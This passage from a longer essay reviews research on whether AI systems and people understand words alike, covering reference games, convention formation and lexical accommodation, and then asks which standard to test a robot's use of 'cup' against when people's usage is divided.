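The result in the middle row surprised the researchers. Those agents could have succeeded by describing the shade of the background, and early in training they communicated mostly about individual pictures. Over hundreds of rounds of training they shifted to categories, although their only hint was that the two pictures never belonged to the same category. Without that hint, adding an opponent that used the sender's messages to forge pictures raised abstractness to 0.594 but left the category score about the same.

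Bouchacourt and Baroni's photographs contained the same hint, but their agents didn't learn the categories. It isn't clear why the results differ, though Bernard and colleagues used far fewer categories, built from five simple features, and let their agents send several symbols at a time.

Tucker, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Human-Like Emergent Communication via Utility, Informativeness, and Complexity*, changed the reward instead. They illustrate the idea with a passenger who has two words for telling an inattentive driver how the steering wheel is turned. If all that matters is driving straight, the best two words mean "straight" and "veering", which are useless for telling the driver to turn left. A pair rewarded for letting the driver work out the angle itself would divide the circle in half, and could use the words for other tasks. So the researchers trained agents to maximise

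λ₁*U* − λ₂*D* − λ₃*C*,

where *U* is success at the task, *D* is how far the listener's reconstruction is from what the speaker saw, and *C* is how much information the words carry. The weights λ determine how much each part counts. Penalising *C* stops the agents from inventing a separate word for every shade.

The agents played a colour game, and the researchers compared the resulting vocabularies with those of 110 human languages. By gradually increasing the penalty on *C*, they obtained vocabularies ranging from a five-word system much like that of the language Ifugao to finer systems like that of Chiquitano. On a scale where 0 is a perfect match, the average distance from a human language to the nearest artificial one was 0.15. For two kinds of agent trained only to succeed at the task, it was 0.42 and 0.38. Part of the resemblance may come from the input, because the agents received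 colours in a format that engineers designed to reflect how different colours look to people, but the agents trained only for success played the same game and their vocabularies were much less like ours.

What an agent perceives also limits which words it can learn. In *Lexical Consensus*, Vera (2026) used a fixed vision network and taught agents made-up words, such as "slithy" and "vorpal", for groups of pictures. The agents most easily learned words for single kinds of thing, and did nearly as well with pairs of kinds that the network represented similarly. With pairs it represented very differently, they did little better than chance. When visual similarity and relatedness in meaning didn't match, the agents' accuracy depended on visual similarity, and relatedness made no measurable difference. Agreeing on words with other agents didn't substantially change how they represented the pictures,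 though the fixed network limited how much those representations could change. If a robot's vision network grouped things by their glaze, the robot would find a word for glazed things easier to learn than "cup".

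## What tests with language models and people found

The agents in those experiments had to invent their signals, whereas language models start with words that people already use. But many things have no standard name, so a model may need to agree on one with its partner, as people do. Researchers have used such cases to study whether a model that succeeds with one partner would succeed with another, and which partner adapts to the other.

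### Success without agreed names

People who play the tangram game soon agree on short names for the shapes. Wang and colleagues tested whether language models also come to such agreements. They had 45 pairs of copies of OpenAI's GPT-5 play 905 rounds, and compared them with recordings of 42 human pairs who had played 3,288:

| | Human pairs | GPT-5 pairs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rounds that succeeded | 99.8% | 95.0% |
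| Turns needed for a correct choice, first 20 rounds | 3.93 | 2.03 |
| Turns needed for a correct choice, whole session | 2.56 | 2.03 |
| Words per turn | about 7 | about 59 |
| Content words per round late in the session, compared with the start | about 30% | about 90% |

The models succeeded by describing each shape at length every time. Where people said "the batman", a model would write something like "lime-green three-pronged crown sitting on a wide, low rectangle with a notch".

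The two models in a pair used many of the same words, which could look as if they had agreed on them. To check, Wang and colleagues combined rounds from different pairs, matching players who had described the same shape at about the same stage of the game but had never played together. If partners share words because of their history, these strangers should share fewer. Among people, the odds that a turn contained a shared expression were nearly seven times as high for real partners as for strangers. With GPT-5, about 98% of turns contained one for both real partners and strangers.

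The overlap between two models' descriptions is therefore no evidence that they agreed on anything. It doesn't prove that they failed to agree either, because two 59-word descriptions of the same shape will almost always share an expression, so real partners could hardly have scored higher than strangers. The unchanging length of the descriptions is better evidence that no agreement formed, although nothing in the game rewarded brevity. The models also had less practice than people, because a session ended as soon as a model wrote the forbidden tag. A pair of models referred to each shape only 1.72 times on average, compared with 3.93 for a human pair. But people were already using shorter descriptions by the second mention, and the models had barely changed theirs.

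Two copies of GPT-5 probably don't need to agree on how to describe a shape, because they had the same training and each describes it much as the other would. Their success is weak evidence of how well GPT-5 would communicate with a person.

### When the partner changes

In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) paired people with GPT-5 as well as with each other. Each pair took turns describing ten tangrams over 50 rounds, so every shape came up five times. The instructions didn't specify whether a partner was a person or an AI system, but 83% of the people paired with GPT-5 guessed correctly.

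| Pair | Correct choices, first 10 rounds | Correct choices, last 10 rounds | Words per description, last 10 rounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two people | 81% | 93% | 6 |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 56% | 99% | 56 |
| A person and GPT-5 | 54% | about 70% | about 30 |

People and GPT-5 can each play this game, but they did badly when paired with each other. GPT-5 did best with a copy of itself, unlike agents that invented their own signals, which often failed with copies of themselves.

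Jones and colleagues ran a second experiment to test whether the mixed pairs had failed only because of GPT-5's communication style. In the first experiment, human pairs mostly compared the shapes to familiar things, such as an ice skater, while GPT-5 mostly described their geometry. GPT-5 was also no more likely to reuse a description that had worked with a person than one that had failed. In the second experiment, GPT-5 was instructed to use comparisons and to shorten its descriptions as the game went on. Its messages then resembled people's in length and kind, and it did reuse the descriptions that had worked. Mixed pairs became slightly more accurate but remained well behind human pairs. Jones and colleagues conclude that agreeing on names also requires partners to interpret what they see in similar ways.

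That conclusion is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish how the interpretations differed. GPT-5 may have misperceived some shapes. If two copies both mistake a raised arm for a tail, one can describe the shape as "the one with the tail" and the other will pick it every time, but a person who sees an arm will look for another shape. The copies' 99% success rate would not show that they shared this mistake.

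*LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which one partner described 12 baskets in a given order, and the other had to find them among 16 and arrange them in that order. The partners could exchange as many messages as they liked. Each pair did this four times with the same baskets and roles. The 32 human pairs improved from 80% correct to over 90%. When GPT-5.2 described the baskets to a person, accuracy started at 85% and then fell by about 15 percentage points per round. When a person described them to GPT-5.2, accuracy started lower than in any other pairing and didn't improve, although these pairs exchanged the most words.

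Some of these failures don't concern meaning. In later rounds, GPT-5.2 sometimes described the baskets in the wrong order, so a person could understand a description perfectly and still put the basket in the wrong place. The model also played with its reasoning switched off to keep its replies quick. Two copies of the model declined from 92% to 77% in this setting, but finished at 92% or 100% in a few extra games with reasoning switched on. A pair that gets 11 of 12 baskets right in the first round has almost no room to improve, yet the researchers took the lack of steady improvement in these games as a lack of common ground.

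Zeng and colleagues also paired different models, which bears more directly on whether success with one partner carries over to another. GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro ended at 50%, whichever of them gave the descriptions. GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 ended at 8% when one of them gave the descriptions and 63% when the other did. These figures are very rough, because each arrangement was tested in at most two games, and today's models are much more capable. Still, someone who had tested GPT-5.2 only with a copy of itself would have had no reason to expect these results.

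### Training a model to agree on names

Models can learn to shorten their descriptions if their training rewards it. Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, trained a version of Google's open model Gemma 3 on games between a speaker model and a listener model. Each game used four pictures and lasted 20 rounds:

1. The speaker model sees the pictures and the game so far, and produces four descriptions of the target.
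2. The listener model makes a guess from each description.
3. The researchers mark the shortest description that led to a correct guess as the best one.
4. They train the speaker to prefer it to every description that was longer or led to a wrong guess.

They then tested the speaker model with human listeners. Over a game with photographs, its descriptions became 41% shorter while listeners' success rose by 16%. With tangrams, its descriptions became 29% shorter and success rose by 27%. Listeners also responded faster to this model than to models that didn't adapt.

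This effect required rewarding both success and brevity. A model rewarded only for success was more accurate, but its descriptions of photographs grew 7% longer over a game. Rewarding only brevity produced short descriptions that a simulated listener could hardly use.

The speaker's success carried over from the model it trained with to people. But the people did all the interpreting, and they saw the right answer after each guess, so they could learn what the speaker meant by a shortened description even if it puzzled them at first. The experiment didn't test whether the speaker could follow names that a person had shortened.

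Researchers could also test whether a model's short names extend to new things. A 2025 study, *Ad hoc conventions generalize to new referents*, tested this with human pairs. People described tangrams before and after playing 30 rounds with a partner using different shapes from the same series, and the naming conventions from the game carried over. If a model and a person agree to call a shape "the dancer", a similar test could show whether the model has adopted the person's way of seeing the shape or has only attached a label to one picture.

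### Who adapts to whom

A robot that learns to call its owner's thermos flask a cup has adapted to her. Blevins (2026), in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, measured this kind of adaptation in real conversations with ChatGPT in eight languages, using up to 5,000 conversations for each. For a given word, the score is

P(the reply contains it, given that the message did) − P(the reply contains it).

ChatGPT adopted its users' nouns about three times as strongly as they adopted its nouns. The score for a word is the difference between how often it appears in replies to messages containing it and how often it appears in all replies. If ChatGPT uses "film" in 54% of its replies to messages containing "film" but in 10% of all its replies, its score for that word is 0.44. ChatGPT's average for common English nouns was roughly 0.44. Its users scored 0.14 when replying to it, and people talking to each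 other scored between 0.10 and 0.13.

In recordings of people giving each other technical support, those asking and those helping had almost the same score. The difference is therefore more likely to come from the model than from one party asking for help and the other giving it. The conversations with models used only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, though, and newer models may behave differently.

When a system repeats its user's words, a difference in meaning can go unnoticed. If a robot's owner calls her flask a cup, a robot that copies her will also say "cup", whatever it would have called the flask otherwise. She could learn more by asking it to list what is on the shelf before she names anything. Two systems can also become more alike in style without any change in what their words refer to. For example, *LLMs syntactically adapt their language use to their conversational partner* (2025) found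 that two language models used increasingly similar sentence structures as they talked.

People also adapt to their partner's wording. In older experiments, they did so more when they thought the partner was a computer. *A model of rational interlocutors* (2026) attributes this to a belief that computers were limited and needed the help. That would explain why Blevins found that people adapt to ChatGPT's wording about as much as to another person's, if they don't see ChatGPT as limited in the same way.

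People write to machines differently than they write to other people. Zhang and Yu (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, compared messages that customers sent to chatbots with those they sent to human staff. The messages to staff scored 14.5% higher for politeness and 5.3% higher for grammar, but neither set was clearly more informative. The scores came from a language model, and the company's data are private, so other researchers can't check the result directly.

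This difference in style can affect whether a system understands a request. Zhang and Yu trained a model on messages to human staff and tested how well it recognised what chatbot users wanted. Adding blunter and more formal versions of the training messages improved its accuracy by 2.9% relative to the original model. Training it only on the blunter versions lowered its accuracy.

A success rate doesn't measure how much of the effort came from the person. In the tangram game, people wrote longer descriptions for GPT-5 than for each other. A round where the person has to add three more details before the model finds the right shape counts the same as one where two words are enough. The owner might also have learned to say "the white cup with the handle" without noticing that the robot rarely understands "the cup".

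### Defining a concept and misapplying it

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) found in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* that testing a model by asking it what a word means can be very misleading. In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme but failed to write lines that followed it. When the researchers asked whether its words rhymed, it correctly answered that they didn't. They call this potemkin understanding, after the sham villages meant to look impressive from outside.

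A short exam works for people because they misunderstand concepts in only a few ways. Suppose that everyone who is wrong about haiku thinks either that the lines have 5, 8 and 5 syllables instead of 5, 7 and 5, or that any three-line poem is a haiku. Then it is enough to ask one question, whether a 5-8-5 poem is a haiku, because only someone who understands the concept will say no.

A model that counts every written vowel as a syllable would also answer no if each syllable in the poem contained exactly one written vowel. But it would be wrong about poems containing "moonlight", which has two syllables and three written vowels, and the exam fails because nobody designed it to catch that mistake.

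Mancoridis and colleagues state the argument more generally. Let *f*\* be the correct way of applying a concept, *F*ₕ the set of ways people might apply it, and *F*ₗ the set of ways language models might. A *keystone* is a smallest set of questions for which *f*\* is the only member of *F*ₕ that gives all the correct answers. They show that a keystone is a valid test for language models if *F*ₗ = *F*ₕ.

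This condition is sufficient but not necessary. The exam would still be valid if models made mistakes that no person makes, as long as each of those mistakes led to a wrong answer. In the haiku example, adding a poem that contains "moonlight" would catch the model that counts vowels. The argument is therefore a reason to look for models' characteristic mistakes and write questions that expose them, not to give up on exams.

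To find out how often models pass such tests without understanding the concept, the researchers asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. They then set the models three tasks using the concepts they had defined correctly:

| Task | Wrong answers |
| --- | --- |
| Decide whether something is an example of the concept | about 27% |
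| Produce an example that meets certain conditions | 40% |
| Change something so that it becomes an example, or stops being one | 40% |

Mancoridis and colleagues report a scaled error rate of 0.55 on the first task. They double the share of wrong answers so that 1 corresponds to guessing, which would get half the answers wrong.

These mistakes could mean that a model has a consistent concept that differs from people's, or that it has no single concept. To separate these possibilities, the researchers asked models to produce examples and non-examples of a concept, and later asked the same models to classify them. The models contradicted themselves about 11% of the time on average, ranging from under 2% for OpenAI's o3-mini to 32% for GPT-4o. GPT-4o's problem therefore seems to be largely inconsistency, which the owner could detect in a robot by asking the same question in two ways.

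A model that is consistent on one task may be inconsistent on another. The researchers also had models write new questions related to ones they had answered correctly, answer the new questions, and then grade their own answers. In one case, Claude correctly worked out that two people were third cousins but then marked that answer wrong. Even o3-mini graded incorrectly about a third of the time on this test.

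The study doesn't show how many of the models' mistakes come from misunderstanding the concepts. Someone who knows what a sonnet is may still write a bad one. The researchers' only comparison with people was to give examples of mistakes that a person who understood the concept wouldn't make. They should have given the same tasks to people who had defined the concepts correctly. The models also date from 2024 and early 2025, so today's much stronger models may make fewer mistakes. The argument about exams doesn't depend on how often models make mistakes, though. A correct definition of "cup" is good evidence that a neighbour knows what cups are, but a model may have learned the definition from dictionaries.

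### Words that steer a model

A definition is more convincing if it has the same effect on a model as the word it defines. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tested this with invented words, using a small version of Gemma 3:

1. They added a word to the model's vocabulary, starting with the list of numbers that stands for an unrelated word.
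2. They collected answers with some property, such as being only one sentence long, and put a request for an answer of the new kind after each question.
3. They adjusted only the new word's numbers until the model gave such answers, and left the rest of the model unchanged.
4. They asked the model what the word meant, or for synonyms.
5. They replaced the word in the request with the model's explanation or synonym, and checked whether its answers still had the property.

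The method worked well for most of the seven properties tested. On average, the new word moved the model 92% of the way from its usual behaviour to that of the training examples. Longer explanations, which another model compiled from Gemma's answers to a questionnaire, moved it 83% of the way.

Some of the synonyms were odd. For a word that produced one-sentence answers, Gemma offered "lack". When the researchers then asked for "a lack answer", the average length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The training answers averaged 1.2 sentences, so "lack" moved the model

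(42.9 − 15.8)/(42.9 − 1.2) ≈ 65%

of the way. It also worked on another Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose median answer shrank from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms, because they affect models alike although people see no connection in meaning.

The researchers judged for themselves that people see no connection, and "lack" isn't their most convincing example. A person asked for "a lack answer" might well leave things out. It is harder to see why "identical" would shorten answers, yet it moved the model 57% of the way to the short answers in another set of examples. Asking for a "tiny" answer moved it 24% of the way towards wrong answers. However, a word can steer a model without being a full synonym, just as "hurry" might shorten a person's answer without meaning "short".

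The results still show that a word can affect a model in a way people wouldn't expect from its ordinary meaning. If two models had used "lack" to get brief answers from each other, their exchanges would often have succeeded, and a person reading them would have had trouble seeing why. Gemini responded as Gemma did, but this is also weak evidence about people, since the same company trained both models.

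### Teaching people a machine's concept

New words could also help people talk about concepts that only machines have. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that borrowing a familiar word encourages people to see human concepts in machines. For example, OpenAI researchers found a single unit in a network that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and it became known as the "sentiment neuron". An unfamiliar name would have reminded people that the unit might not track exactly what they mean by sentiment.

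They assume from the start that people and machines have different concepts. Their best evidence that people can learn a machine's concepts comes from chess. AlphaZero, a chess program, became stronger than any human player by playing against itself. Lisa Schut and colleagues developed methods for finding concepts in AlphaZero that chess players didn't have and for teaching those concepts to people. They successfully taught them to four of the world's leading grandmasters, each of whom had won a world championship title.

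This is close to what Cappelen and Dever call integration, in which people acquire alien content for themselves. The study looked for concepts that were new but teachable, and chose pupils as close as possible to AlphaZero's level. Its success therefore shows that people can learn some machine concepts, but not that they could learn all of them or that an ordinary player could learn these.

It is also unclear whether the grandmasters learned AlphaZero's concept or formed one of their own that leads to the same moves. A grandmaster might explain a move by the safety of her king when AlphaZero's choice depended on something else. Researchers could test this with positions where the two explanations lead to different moves.

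### Finding a mismatch during joint work

*Alignment Games* (Subramonyam, Agrawala and Follmer, 2025) proposes a way for people to find differences in meaning while they work with an AI system, since most won't run experiments on it first. In the paper's example, someone asks for a science-camp poster to be "more visually appealing for a five-year-old". The request could reasonably mean either bright colours and cartoons, which the AI system adds, or bolder shapes and less text, which the person wanted.

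If the person answers "make it less childish", the system might remove the cartoons and leave all the text. She has corrected the poster without finding out how the system understood her. Subramonyam and colleagues suggest that the system should instead show its interpretation in a form that she can change. They call this a conceptual frame, and it includes:

- which features matter, such as colour, lettering and pictures;
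- what those features should be like, such as bright, rounded and cartoon-like;
- how they depend on each other, since larger letters may need a different layout;
- what the result must satisfy, such as being scientifically accurate;
- which considerations matter most.

The person can compare this with what she had in mind. She might notice that the amount of text isn't on the list, add it, and rank readability above novelty. She could also change the whole approach by asking for something like a poster in a children's museum instead of a birthday invitation. An alignment game is a structured series of such moves, each giving the partners feedback about where they differ.

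The two frames need only be compatible enough for the task, so the proposal fits the view that similar concepts can suffice. It also adds specific points of comparison, since two people can agree that colour matters but disagree about which colours to use or how important they are. But the person must notice that something is missing from the list, which is easier with a poster than with a concept like "cup", whose doubtful cases she may never have considered.

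Subramonyam and colleagues developed the framework from research in psychology and from existing software, and illustrated it with examples from teaching, programming and writing. They don't assume that the frame a system displays reflects what happens inside it. A system could list "less text" as a priority and still fill the poster with words, just as GPT-4o could explain a rhyme scheme it didn't follow. One could check the list as Hewitt and colleagues checked Gemma's explanations, by replacing the original request with the list and seeing whether the system makes the same kind of poster.

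## What to test against when people's usage is divided

All these tests compare a system's use of a word with people's, which is harder when people use the word differently. Suppose the robot leaves a Japanese tea bowl on the shelf when its owner asks for all the cups. To tell whether it made a mistake, she has to know whether a tea bowl is a cup, and her neighbours may disagree about that.

### How often people differ

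In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) tried to count how many versions of an ordinary concept exist. In their first experiment, 1,799 people in the United States made judgements about either ten animals or ten politicians. Each person had one target, such as a finch, and saw 36 pairs of the others, such as a whale and a penguin. From each pair, they picked the one more similar to the target. Every pair came up twice, so the researchers could tell a settled opinion from a careless answer.

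People repeated their own earlier answer 88% of the time, but the researchers estimated agreement between different people at 50%. A statistical model then grouped people with similar answers, favoring fewer groups and adding another only when the differences were too large to be slips. This produced 5 to 13 groups for each animal and 9 to 19 for each politician. Allowing for versions missed by the sample, Marti and colleagues estimate that even common nouns have at least ten to thirty variants of meaning. A second experiment, with questions such as "Is a finch smart?", produced similar numbers.

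People were largely unaware of this. They guessed that about two thirds of others would agree with them, almost regardless of how many did, and most thought they were in the majority even when hardly anyone shared their answer. An engineer writing a test for the robot therefore shouldn't rely on her impression that everyone uses a word as she does.

The 50% figure is hard to interpret. If 70% of a large group choose one of two answers, two random members agree with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 58%. An even split gives the lowest possible value, 50%. The researchers explain their figure as the chance that two people agree on a question, but it can't be simply that, because they report agreement as low as 33% for some concepts. The groups are better evidence because the model compared whole sets of answers.

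The experiment also doesn't show that people apply these words to different things. Someone who thinks of penguins as noisy and plump, and more like whales than eagles, can still pick out the same birds as everyone else. As Scientific American's *People Differ Widely in Their Understanding of Even a Simple Concept* points out, no one confuses penguins with albatrosses. Most of the differences are probably in people's conceptions, which can differ even when the content of the concept is the same.

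An earlier experiment, reported by Martí, Piantadosi and Kidd (2019) in *Same Words, Same Context, Different Meanings*, came closer to testing content. They asked 104 people whether words applied to particular cases, for instance whether dusk is day or night and whether a 17-year-old is an adult or a child. They found about five groups for each word. But they chose borderline cases, and people had to pick one of two opposites, so the result is weak evidence of how often people differ over ordinary cases.

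In a classic 1970s study of the word "cup", the linguist William Labov showed people pictures of vessels of various heights and widths. They agreed on what to call the extreme shapes but disagreed about those in between. They were also more likely to call a vessel a bowl if it held food.

Labov summarised his results in a formula, which Université Sorbonne Nouvelle's *Sémantique distributionnelle*, a teaching handout, reproduces. Suppose a vessel is 1 + *r* times as wide as it is deep. Up to some value *r*₁, people always call it a cup. Beyond a higher value *r*₂ they never do, and in between they do so with probability

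(*r*₂ − *r*)/(*r*₂ − *r*₁).

Features such as a handle or a saucer raise *r*₁. If *r*₁ is 0.4 and *r*₂ is 1.2, a vessel twice as wide as it is deep has a 25% chance of being called a "cup". If adding a saucer raises *r*₁ to 0.8, the chance rises to 50%. The formula doesn't distinguish between a quarter of speakers always saying "cup" and every speaker saying it a quarter of the time.

### Different cut-offs and different criteria

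People can disagree about a word because they use different cut-offs or different criteria. Two people might both think that a sport has to be strenuous but disagree about how strenuous, which is a difference in cut-off. Someone else might care more about rules and competition, which is a different criterion. Verheyen and Storms (2013) present a method for separating these two kinds of disagreement in *A Mixture Approach to Vagueness and Ambiguity*.

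The difference shows in the order in which people accept examples. If everyone judges by effort, anyone who accepts darts as a sport should also accept hiking, which takes more effort. People who judge by rules and competition will tend to accept darts more readily than hiking. Researchers can therefore use a statistical model to look for groups of people who rank the examples differently.

Verheyen and Storms applied such a model to the answers of 250 first-year psychology students, who had judged 24 possible members of each of eight categories. For fruit, vegetables and furniture, differences in cut-off were enough to explain the disagreements. For the other five categories, the students fell into groups with different criteria. They split 51% to 49% on sports and 46%, 31% and 23% on sciences. The groups still had a lot in common. For example, the two rankings of sports had a correlation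 of 0.91.

People also disagree about what to call household containers. In *Between versus Within-Language Differences in Linguistic Categorization*, White, Storms and colleagues (2016) showed Belgians pictures of containers and asked whether a given word applied to each. For the Dutch word "doos" (roughly "box"), 448 Dutch speakers fell into three groups of 46%, 37% and 17%. The researchers also tested French speakers with the nearest French words. Answers from a mix of Dutch and French speakers were only slightly less consistent than answers from speakers of one language, so two Dutch speakers may differ about as much as a Dutch speaker and a French speaker.

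A robot can compromise between people's different cut-offs for a word by choosing one in the middle, which some people will share, but a compromise between different criteria can produce a usage that nobody shares.

### Three ways of using "cup"

Suppose everyone in a town agrees that a china coffee cup is a cup and that a dinner plate isn't, but that they use the word in three different ways for other vessels:

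| Group | Share | Paper cup | Mug | Tea bowl |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shape speakers exclude anything shaped like a bowl | 45% | cup | cup | not a cup |
| Mug speakers treat mugs as a separate kind of thing | 35% | cup | not a cup | cup |
| China speakers require china or pottery | 20% | not a cup | cup | cup |
| Everyone who says "cup" | | 80% | 65% | 55% |

Three robots take a test on all five vessels. The lenient robot calls all three disputed vessels cups. The shape robot answers as the shape speakers do. The dice robot answers at random in proportion to the town's opinions, so it calls the paper cup a cup 80% of the time. All three are right about the coffee cup and the plate. Whether they pass depends on the standard:

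| Standard | Lenient robot | Shape robot | Dice robot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The majority's answer for each vessel | passes | fails | passes 29% of the time |
| Experts, if they are china speakers | fails | fails | passes 7% of the time |
| The answers of at least one group | fails | passes | passes 46% of the time |
| The share of people who give each answer | fails | fails | passes |
| Only the vessels on which all groups agree | passes | passes | passes |

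Disagreement among people limits how well any robot can do. If a share *p* of people call a vessel a cup, two random people agree about it with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)². This is 68% for the paper cup, 54.5% for the mug and 50.5% for the tea bowl, or about 58% on average. The lenient robot always gives the most common answer, so it agrees with a random person 67% of the time, and no robot can do better without knowing whom it is talking to. If the pass mark were 90% agreement on the disputed vessels, every robot and every person in town would fail.

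A robot told whose answers it has to match can do better, but people also contradict themselves. Suppose someone departs from her settled opinion with probability *s* each time she answers, whatever the question. The chance that two of her answers to the same question agree is then 1 − 2*s*(1 − *s*). If that chance is 88%, as in Marti and colleagues' experiment, *s* is about 6.4%. Even a robot told her settled opinion about every vessel would match only about 94% of her answers.

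In *Concept Representations in Vector Space*, Durstewitz and Buehler (2026) used people's consistency as a ceiling in this way. They had 125 people write short definitions of nine concepts, such as "plant" and "jacket", and then choose which of two descriptions better matched their understanding, for example a tall oak or a small potted orchid for "plant". When a question came up again, people gave the same answer 89.3% of the time. The researchers compared their predictions with this figure instead of 100%. By the calculation above, a perfect prediction could do slightly better than 89.3%. But people who remember their first answer will seem more consistent than they are.

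### Majority vote and experts

A majority vote is reasonable when a system has to give everyone the same answer, as when a shop decides which heading to list tea bowls under, because it contradicts as few people as possible on each item. But the lenient robot gets a perfect score by this standard even though nobody in town uses "cup" as it does. A different pair of groups makes up the majority for each vessel, so the majority's answers taken together don't match any one person's usage. Marti and colleagues mention a similar warning from the psychologists Tucker and Messick in 1963, that an "average person" may not resemble any actual participant in a study.

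A small share of people can also decide a vote. If six in every hundred people stopped calling tea bowls cups, the lenient robot would fail and the shape robot would pass, even though neither robot had changed.

Experts are a better standard for words on which people would accept correction, as Burge's patient did with "arthritis". In Verheyen and Storms's study, most students were more willing to call a whale a fish than to call an oyster one, while a smaller group was more willing to accept the oyster. A biologist would say that neither is a fish, and most students would probably accept the correction. A vote among the students would then have measured how many of them knew some biology.

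But experts sometimes use a word for their own purposes. In an example from Martí and colleagues, toxicologists call anything that could cause harm a hazard, even water, because drinking far too much of it is dangerous. Other people use "hazard" for things that are likely to cause harm. When toxicologists listed coffee as a hazard, a California judge apparently took them to mean that it was dangerous and ruled that consumers needed a warning. A system that used "hazard" as toxicologists do would needlessly alarm most people.

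Courts have also set expert usage aside. Botanists call a tomato a fruit, but in 1893 the US Supreme Court decided that it was a vegetable for tax purposes, because the law should follow the ordinary meaning of words. Experts may disagree among themselves too, as biologists do about what "species" and "gene" mean.

### Separate standards for each group

The town could instead accept any robot that uses the word as one group of residents does. This seems right for a robot that serves one household, since its owner needs it to understand her and not the average resident. The town would also be recognising that the shape robot uses "cup" coherently, whereas the lenient robot's critics can't find any human speaker who uses the word as that robot does.

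It is hard to know which group someone belongs to. The students who split over sports were all studying psychology at the same university, and only a statistical analysis of their answers revealed the groups. A person's accent or job may not reveal whether they think a mug is a cup.

Asking people to define the word may not help much either. Durstewitz and Buehler used a language model to convert the definitions and the descriptions into lists of numbers, and predicted that people would choose the description closer to their own definition. The prediction was right 63.0% of the time, compared with 60.6% when they used another participant's definition instead. This method therefore detected only a little information about people's personal understanding in their definitions.

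Questions about particular cases can be much more informative. In the town, asking people about the paper cup and the mug would identify their group, because each group gives a different pair of answers. The robot could ask its owner both questions on the first day. It would still have a problem when a guest from another group asks for a cup, or when the owner and her husband belong to different groups.

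### Matching the whole range of answers

Some researchers compare a system's answers with the full range of people's answers instead of with one right answer. *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (2026) argues that a model's match with average human performance can hide differences between individuals, and that researchers should ask whether the model reproduces those differences. This matters, for example, when a system is used to predict how drivers will understand a road sign. If 20% of them will misread it, a system that gives only the most common reading will miss the problem.

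*Naming, Describing, and Quantifying Visual Objects in Humans and LLMs* (2024) sampled several answers from each model, as if from different speakers, and compared how often each answer occurred with how often people gave it. The match was weak to moderate for names of objects. All the models failed to match people's choices of quantifiers, such as "few" and "most".

A perfect match wouldn't show that a system uses a word the way any one person does. The dice robot matches the town exactly on each vessel, but if its owner asks it the same question twice, it gives the same answer only about 58% of the time. It also mixes the groups' views, so it sometimes says that none of the disputed vessels is a cup, which nobody in town believes. A stricter test would compare whole sets of answers and require 45% of the simulated speakers to answer consistently like shape speakers, 35% like mug speakers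 and 20% like china speakers. A system could pass that test by playing many different people, but the owner still wouldn't know which meaning her own robot uses when it fetches the cups.

### Counting only the agreed cases

If a robot brings a plate when its owner asks for a cup, it is wrong by everyone's standards. Testing only cases where everyone agrees avoids taking sides, and any failure is clearly the system's mistake. This makes it a good first test for any system that serves a whole town.

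Testing only on cases people agree about is a poor final test, because every robot in the example passes. A robot that calls everything except plates a cup would also pass if the coffee cup and the plate were the only agreed cases. *Color Names in Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that models that handle both pictures and text named typical colours much as people do, but diverged significantly from people on less typical ones. A test restricted to the best examples of red and blue would not have shown this difference.

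The agreed cases can also be scarce. White and colleagues found considerable disagreement even about containers they had expected to be clear cases. Complete agreement is too much to require, because people make slips. If 100 people believe that something is a cup, but each has a 6.4% chance of giving the wrong answer, the probability that all 100 say "cup" is about 0.1%. Someone therefore has to decide how much agreement is enough. With a threshold of 80%, the paper cup would count as an agreed case, and the china speakers' usage would be disregarded.

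### Splitting the word

Another response is to stop asking what the word really applies to. In a 2011 paper, *Verbal Disputes*, the philosopher David Chalmers described a dispute as verbal, roughly, if it arises only because the parties use a word differently. He proposed testing for this by barring the word and seeing whether they still disagree about anything.

One of his examples comes from William James. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the tree is always between them. Whether the man goes round the squirrel depends on what "go round" means. He does if it means being north of the squirrel, then east, south and west of it. He doesn't if it means being in front of the squirrel, then beside it and behind it, because the squirrel always faces him. If people agree about where the man and the squirrel were, giving the two meanings separate names settles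 the dispute.

The same method would give the town three words: "cup-shape", "cup-mug" and "cup-china". A robot could take a separate test for each. If it passes all three, it can make every distinction that people in town make with "cup", regardless of which one it uses "cup" for. That result is more informative than any in the table above, and nobody has to decide whose usage is right.

But the owner will still say "cup", and the robot will have to work out which of the three she means. Splitting also works less well for differences in cut-off. If each person accepts vessels up to a slightly different width, the town will need almost as many words as it has people.

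Chalmers also acknowledged that the method might not always work. Some disagreements may involve concepts so basic that the parties can't express them in other terms. Barring the word for such a concept would leave the parties unable to say what they disagree about.

### Deciding what the word should mean

A community can decide what a word will mean rather than discover what people already mean by it. People disagree about whether a 17-year-old is an adult, but a law that sets the voting age at 18 settles the question for voting. Philosophers call the deliberate improvement of concepts conceptual engineering. According to *On Travelling Concepts* (Stokhof, 2025), supporters of this practice believe that some concepts promote worthy moral or political goals and others hinder them, and that philosophers should help design better ones.

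Testing against a stipulated meaning works best when the person who sets it has recognised authority and others can check what she decided. An owner can tell her robot that tea bowls count as cups in her house, and then test it against that rule. Stokhof asks who has this authority in general, and how anyone would persuade other people to adopt the new meaning. If the town council announced that mugs were no longer cups, most people would keep calling them cups. A robot that followed the announcement would have the official concept but would misunderstand most people's requests for cups.

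The decision also changes what the test measures. A robot that follows the owner's rule has learned the meaning she chose, which doesn't show that it already understood what people meant by "cup". If the company that made the robot chooses the meaning, it can choose one that the robot already follows.

### Whose meaning of "conscious"?

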